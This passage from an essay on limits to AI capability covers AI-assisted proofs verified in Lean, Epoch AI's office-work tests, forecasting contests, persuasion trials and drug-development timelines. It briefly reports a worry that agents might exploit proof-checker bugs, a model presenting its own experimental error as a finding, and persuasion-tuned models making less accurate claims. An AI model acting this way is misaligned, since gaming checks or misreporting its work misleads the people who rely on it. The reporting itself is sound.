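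Volunteers ruled out all four possible problems within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a clean copy of the statement to check that no term had been redefined to make the theorem trivial. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

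Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one of them after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner has not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Aaronson noted on the day of the release that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

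A certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its Navier-Stokes result, described below, does not correspond to the written proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore establishes the theorem but does not show whether the written argument is sound.

### Attempts at a readable version

Alpöge also had a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it "slop" and did not publish it. For comparison, the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs people have written, takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages.

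Volunteers first tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this removed only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6 percent of the code. Most of the rest built tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite made with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Jay calculates that this would come to under 1,300 pages of prose at the original ratio of code to prose. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six different kernels accepted it.

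By early December nobody had written out a complete proof for human readers. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic bound. Both authors explain how the conclusion follows from the hard step, but they still rely on the Lean code for that step. Aaronson expects people will probably need years to understand the whole proof.

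### Navier-Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time, a failure called blowup. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as is the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI answered the official problem on 8 September 2026 by proving that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the problem allows. TechSpot reports that an internal model produced the proof using millions of dollars of computing. At about the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released blowup proofs for several related equations, also with substantial AI input. Tao (2026) traced the strategy behind these proofs to the human mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy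 adds ever finer ripples to a flow, and the larger movements amplify each new ripple until it dominates.

Alpöge and Buckmaster went further on 20 November and proved blowup without any outside force. With heavy use of AI, they computed an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao notes that experts had expected this to be one way to solve the problem. AI helped people carry out a known plan that had been too difficult to complete.

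The VP ≠ VNP problem was solved three days later. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table's rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of a 100 × 100 table in about a million operations, but the best known methods for the permanent need more than 10³⁰. Theorists had suspected since the late 1970s that no fast method exists for the permanent.

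Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP over ordinary numbers, each with a version in Lean, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Such a proof has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of, so testing many candidate methods would not have been enough.

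### Better ideas or more work?

Some of AI's advantage is speed. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

Machines can also make more attempts. TechSpot reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. Most of the October results needed only one prompt each, but a single prompt can start a very long search, and a list of solved problems leaves out the failures. Still, thousands of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, so the number of attempts can hardly be the whole explanation.

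Patience with length matters less than one might expect from the figure of 17 million lines. If Jay's estimate is roughly right, the shortened proof is not much longer than Masullo's draft, and people have written longer proofs. Length may have helped with the search, though, because a person often has to simplify half an argument before continuing, whereas Claude could apparently continue with a clumsy version.

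The ideas are harder to judge. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. The proof does seem to connect many areas. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a vast theory linking number theory to symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. No person can readily draw on all of that work, so this looks like the advantage Swanson exploited with fish oil, on a far larger scale.

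It is still unclear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. The Unique Games proof is better evidence of originality, because Moshkovitz found its central construction so alien.

### What people contributed

The Riemann proof seems to have needed human guidance, unlike other recent AI results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). Alpöge chose the analogy with Stepanov, worked out a toy case and steered Claude towards a setting where the same trick might work. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Only he has given a detailed account of who did what, and other experts cannot yet assess it. One expert told Quanta that the announcement "reads like it was written by an insane person",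 and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Other people contributed indirectly by building Lean and Mathlib and by proving the published theorems that the argument uses. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers made a similar point about the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that an OpenAI model settled in May. The model used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but Gowers did not think any human should get credit for the solution. That seems fair, since every mathematician builds on earlier work.

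Mathematicians have compared AI results in their field to milestones in computer game-playing. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called the Navier-Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison to Move 37, a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake. In chess, for some years after 1997, a person working with a program could beat the program alone. The Riemann proof looks like a product of a similar stage in mathematics, while many of OpenAI's October results look like products of the next stage.

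For proving theorems, then, the first claim in the case for superhuman AI is true, because proofs of these statements existed that the best people had not found. Researchers could not have improved the Max Cut guarantee after 1995, but they had not proved that it couldn't be improved, which AI did 31 years later.

The second claim also holds for this task, most clearly for the results that models produced from a single prompt. There is less evidence for it in other parts of a mathematician's job, such as choosing good questions and explaining the answers. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier-Stokes problem matters little for practical work such as weather forecasting. He thought its value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it, and he feared that an AI-generated solution might spoil it as a source of further advances.

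### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that employees do regularly, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements that it would apply to a person's work, and a score of 100 percent meant it would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

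Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages in October, at 65 percent each, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Again, no model produced work on any task that Epoch would have accepted without revision.

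A model can score 82 percent and still fail every task, because one serious mistake can ruin a piece of work. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82 percent of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only about 14 percent of the time. At 98 percent per requirement, it would meet all ten about 82 percent of the time. A modest improvement could therefore make many tasks pass at once.

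Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

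Epoch is one organisation with its own taste, and a capable outsider might also fail some of its tasks on the first day, but neither point would excuse mistaking a faulty experiment for a discovery.

AI has already caught up with people on a few tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now leave part of that work to AI. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best overall average also rose quickly, by 17 points in about three weeks.

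### Uneven abilities elsewhere

Other tests show the same unevenness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar profile for that model's predecessor. These rankings compare models with each other, so they do not show how far either model is from the best human programmers.

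*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The post also quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, calling the model "jagged AGI". Theoretical physics is close to mathematics, so success there is only weak evidence of ability in laboratory work.

In October 2025 the data company Scale AI reported that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Some agents handed in truncated videos or empty folders. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is out of date, but it shows how far AI's performance on freelance work lagged behind its performance in mathematics at the time.

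### Why success at proofs may not carry over

The proof checker Lean can reject an invalid proof without human help, so a system can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did. At Epoch, a person had to read every submission. A model cannot easily replace that reader as long as it rates its own work above better work.

Unreliability also matters less in research mathematics than in professional work such as accounting, where each set of books has to be right. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis in only one of a thousand attempts would still have settled the question.

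Conjectures are also unusually well specified. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and everything a solver needs is in the published literature. Some of Epoch's requirements for a chart, however, are unwritten habits of its designers. In the October test, models were weaker at picking up such patterns from examples than at clearly defined work like coding and data analysis.

All three differences are matters of degree. Programmers can write tests for much of their code, and engineers can simulate a chip before anyone makes it, so success may spread to those fields sooner than to management or history. The differences explain why machines might take longer to pass people at some kinds of work, but they don't set a ceiling. Epoch's scores are rising, so the delay could be short.

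People disagree most about whether AI research is more like mathematics or office work. Williams reports that Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams replies that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, but adds that making AI models more capable involves a good deal of mathematical optimisation. It also involves deciding which experiments to run and noticing when one has gone wrong, both of which the models did badly at Epoch.

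## Forecasting and persuasion, where noise may set the limit

A system that thinks hard enough may find out whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but it cannot work out who will win an election in 2040, because much of what will decide the election has not happened yet. The best argument for a low ceiling on intelligence starts from cases like this, where chance decides much of the result. In these cases, moderate skill captures most of the possible accuracy, and extra intelligence adds almost nothing.

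### Why prediction runs out

Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow until they dominate the forecast. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements would then add two days of useful forecasts, and instruments a million times more precise would add only 40 days. The real limit is lower, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks.

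Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction also limit intelligence, since good decisions depend on good predictions. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) quotes him as writing that beyond some horizon, uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help.

Political history may be even harder to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years comparing experts' long-range political forecasts with those of ordinary newspaper readers, and the experts did no better. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that such long-range forecasting is impossible. They pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female. The twentieth century would then have gone very differently, in ways no forecaster could have known.

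*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) states the argument mathematically. Forecastability is

F = H(Y) − H(Y | I)

where H measures uncertainty in bits, Y is the outcome and I is everything the forecaster knows. For the toss of a fair coin, H(Y) is one bit, and nothing a forecaster normally knows reduces it, so F is zero. When F is close to zero, the best possible forecast is hardly better than the long-run average, and a more complex model cannot improve on it.

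### What a perfect forecaster would gain

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's own mistake.

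If an event has a chance of 0.8, a perfect forecaster says 0.8 and expects a score of 0.16. A forecaster who says 0.7 expects 0.17, and so gets eight-ninths of the possible improvement over saying 0.5. The remaining gap is hard to detect, because the two would have to answer about 250 independent questions like this one before the perfect forecaster's expected lead reached twice its standard error.

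But the chance of 0.8 depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 300 events all look 80 percent likely, and a better researcher discovers that 200 of them have a 95 percent chance and the other 100 only 50 percent. The average is still 80 percent, but the expected score falls from 0.16 to 0.115, more than four times the gain from correcting 0.7 to 0.8. The error is therefore irreducible only with the information available, and a system that finds or understands more information has a lower floor.

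Nobody can work out the lowest possible forecasting error from the results, either. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters see only what happened, never the probability they should have given.

### Sotala's reply

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that people are near them. The main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run from 2011. Most of its best participants, the "superforecasters", had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, so the analysts' accuracy was not the limit. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, on a version of the Brier score that gives numbers twice as large as the one above. Superforecasters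 predicting 300 days ahead were also more accurate than the others predicting 100 days ahead.

People may also forecast badly because they get too little feedback. Weather forecasters, who face the same task every day and soon find out if they were right, become very good at it. Intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never learn the answer. Sotala cites research that found expertise in jobs like weather forecasting and little in jobs like intelligence analysis. A machine could practise on thousands of past events, so poor human results in fields without feedback are weak evidence that nothing better is possible.

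Weather forecasting shows how much room for improvement there can be below a hard limit. The useful range of forecasts has grown by roughly a day per decade. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast, a system trained on past weather data, beat the leading conventional model on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested.

The superforecasters' questions mostly concerned the following year, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. Their success does not show that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, and Kahneman and Klein may well be right that nobody can. Sotala's argument does not include an estimate of how much better a machine could be than a superforecaster.

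### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor, who attribute human power to knowledge and tools, think people are already close to the limit in two areas. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

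They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poorly calibrated probabilities. The word "meaningfully" is a bigger problem, because if the task is as noisy as they believe, even a perfect forecaster would win by only a small margin, which they could dismiss as meaningless.

The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with most of their essay but, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), calls this prediction a great test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he argues, there may be something special about the human level. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. But a plateau would be weaker evidence than Alexander suggests. Noise might prevent both people and machines from forecasting any better, which would reveal little about tasks with less noise.

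### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tested AI forecasters against people since 2024. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, asks only about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program generates the other half from public data on topics like share prices and armed conflict. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024. AI systems answer new rounds, and FRI adjusts everyone's scores for question difficulty.

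Superforecasters were ahead of AI models when *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test. In October 2025 they had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). FRI then switched to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50 percent scores 50. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8.

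AI systems matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July FRI announced overall parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and FRI considers the results better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

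This was faster than most forecasters had expected. In an FRI survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of the superforecasters thought such a win would mean little, because so many of the questions reward access to data.

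In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, also objects that the human scores come from one occasion two years earlier, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. A reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the comparison instead favors the humans, because FRI compares each AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member.

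### What the market price contributes

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench can see the price from ten days earlier, which already combines the opinions of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the price helps. FRI's own test models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, hardly better than always saying 50 percent. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

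Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions from their round, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that lead is real, the market price was not at the noise floor.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also found that six models with no internet access barely beat the historical average for each type of event. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts.

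These results give good reason to doubt that most AI forecasters have much independent judgement. They are weaker evidence against the claim of parity, because the superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn of 2026, which would address the outdated baseline, but no result had appeared by early December.

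### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held from January to April 2026. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records and gave them three days for each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so Good Judgment's objection that the humans worked alone doesn't apply here. Their opponents were the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

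On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bot team's probability for yes and h is the humans' probability. A score of zero is a tie. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the humans did.

| Contest | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
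| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap of 0.26 is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual people did better than the team score suggests, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

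An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

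### How to read a tie

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because no contest shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained people. But the results would look the same if AI were slightly better or slightly worse. The Metaculus professionals answered 99 questions, well short of the 250 needed to detect the gap in the Brier example. Many ForecastBench questions also give a better forecaster little advantage, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent. If an event's chance is 0.97, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 0.95 expects 0.0295.

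A ceiling at the human level would also produce a tie, but the bots should then stop improving. Their score rose from −20 to about −1 in under a year, but the change between spring and summer was too small to show whether they had slowed down. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling because some of their flaws look easy to fix. For example, they cannot read some web pages that people can.

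They can also gather information that few people would have time to find. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Extra information of this kind lowers the floor itself, as it did when the better researcher sorted the 300 events into two groups.

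Noise does not explain all human forecasting errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters were among the groups that underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Alpöge and Claude solved one in November by proving the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise is weak evidence, and all these errors concern a single trend, but a group that is repeatedly wrong in the same direction has not reached the limit set by noise.

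On this evidence, AI is more likely to tie with human forecasters and then pass them than to stop at their level, although its lead may be small on short-range questions. Even a small lead could be worth a lot of money. The founder of one company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, by betting on many questions quickly, but that the easy money there had since run out.

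There may be more room for improvement on questions that people answer badly. Policymakers want to know how a decision would change the outcome, and AI systems did markedly worse on such conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year ago. FRI is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and observe the whole spread of outcomes. They could then measure, at least within the game, how far people's and machines' forecasts are from the noise floor.

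### Trials of persuasion

Persuasion is also noisy, because what people believe after a conversation depends on much besides the arguments they heard. Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was only about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely between studies, so the average may hide real differences.

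*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants to find what makes a model persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Size mattered less, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding only about 1.6 percentage points to the change in people's opinions. The most effective methods got models to use more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

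*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models with short videos of human advocates. The models moved opinions on immigration by 0.203 scale points on average, and the videos moved them by 0.135. But the comparison favored the models, because a person in a video cannot answer objections.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave human persuaders a much better chance. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that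 of a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over untrained people. Even the most persuasive individual's estimated effect was four points lower than AI's. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the human group. So the best people tested were not near the ceiling in text conversations about politics, even though the task is noisy.

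The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they used 54 percent more checkable facts but were not clearly more persuasive. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

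The lead therefore seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver, not from better arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human slowness as irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered here. The lead might be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. The lead is also no reason to expect AI to keep getting more persuasive as it gets faster, because people's reading speed is limited.

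### Acting against one's own interest

Participants lose nothing by changing an answer in a survey, so none of these results tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated, so researchers cannot assume that a system that changes opinions will also change behaviour.

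In their last trial, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to give real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test, arguing that people often give to charity voluntarily.

Phishing is closer to what they had in mind, because clicking a fraudulent link is against the victim's interest. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Emails written entirely by AI got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. The sample was small, the models are now old, and a click is a minor mistake compared with handing over one's savings. Researchers could not ethically run a trial that tried to talk people into serious harm, so better evidence will probably have to come from records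 of real fraud.

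## Experiments, time and resources as limits on what intelligence achieves

Mathematicians need little except time to think, but drug developers also need chemicals, patients and permission. If thinking is only a small part of most work, machines could far exceed human ability and still change less than people expect. Kelly made this objection to "thinkism". It casts doubt on the third claim in the case for superhuman AI, that passing the human level makes a large practical difference.

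### Marginal returns to intelligence

The idea of marginal returns comes from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much being smarter helps with a task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

Amodei lists five limits. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed. For example, cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even the best forecaster to predict without error. Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as Amodei thinks they did with nuclear power. The last limit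 is the laws of physics, which no intelligence can break.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. For example, it might replace a slow experiment on animals with a faster one on cells in a dish. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already made many laboratory experiments unnecessary. It had to learn from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, but it can now predict in minutes a shape that might have taken a laboratory months to determine.

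### What happens when thinking takes no time

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes four years, so it runs only 2.5 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the speed-up of the whole project, p is the share of the time that thinking used to take, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If p is 0.6, thinking ten times faster makes S 2.2, and no value of s can raise S above 2.5. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person would finish the project only slightly sooner than one that thinks 100 times faster.

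The formula holds the experiments fixed, but a better thinker may need fewer of them. Suppose the four years consist of 16 three-month experiments, run one after another.

| Thinking | Experiments needed | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 16 | 10 years | 1 |
| Human speed | 4 | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Ten times faster | 16 | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| Instant | 16 | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Instant | 8 | 2 years | 5 |
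| Instant | 4 | 1 year | 10 |

Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains come from choosing better experiments. Suppose a laboratory plans 16 experiments, each switching off a different gene, to find the one that causes a disease. It could instead give each gene a four-digit binary code, from 0000 to 1111, and run only four experiments at the same time. Each experiment would switch off every gene that has a 1 in a particular position. If the disease disappears in only the second and third experiments, gene 0110 is the cause.

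This takes three months instead of four years. But four yes-or-no results can distinguish only 16 cases, and three can distinguish only eight, so if any of the genes could be the cause, three experiments could not guarantee an answer, however intelligent the researcher. Nor could any researcher get the results in less than three months. The plan also fails if two genes cause the disease together, or if switching off eight genes at once kills the cells. The number of experiments that intelligence can save therefore depends on the subject, and nobody has measured it for most sciences.

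### A drug that took 18 months to design

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and then design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the company had a molecule ready for formal development roughly 18 months after finding the target. A review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026), reports that this stage usually takes the industry three to five years.

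The later stages have been much slower. The table gives the dates of the first trial in patients, from *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and the company's plans, as reported in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 1.5 years |
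| Further laboratory work and safety tests in healthy volunteers (Phase 1) | Mid-2021 to April 2023 | 1.8 years |
| First trial in patients (Phase 2a) | April 2023 to August 2024 | 1.3 years |
| Gap before the next trial | August 2024 to September 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Large confirmatory trial (Phase 3, planned) | September 2026 to December 2029 | 3.3 years |
| Application and approval (if all goes well) | December 2029 to September 2030 | 0.8 years |

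If the trial succeeds, rentosertib will have taken just under 11 years to develop. With an ordinary design stage it would have taken 12 to 14, so AI has made the whole project 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even an instant design would have saved only another year and a half.

Much of the delay comes from finding patients. In the Phase 2a trial, each person took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 16 months because the 71 participants joined gradually. For Phase 3, Insilico expects to take 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics, or about one patient per site every four months.

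AI has reduced the number of experiments in drug design. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme, whereas a conventional programme may involve thousands. Trials in people have not improved in the same way. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 percent passed Phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, which is the usual rate.

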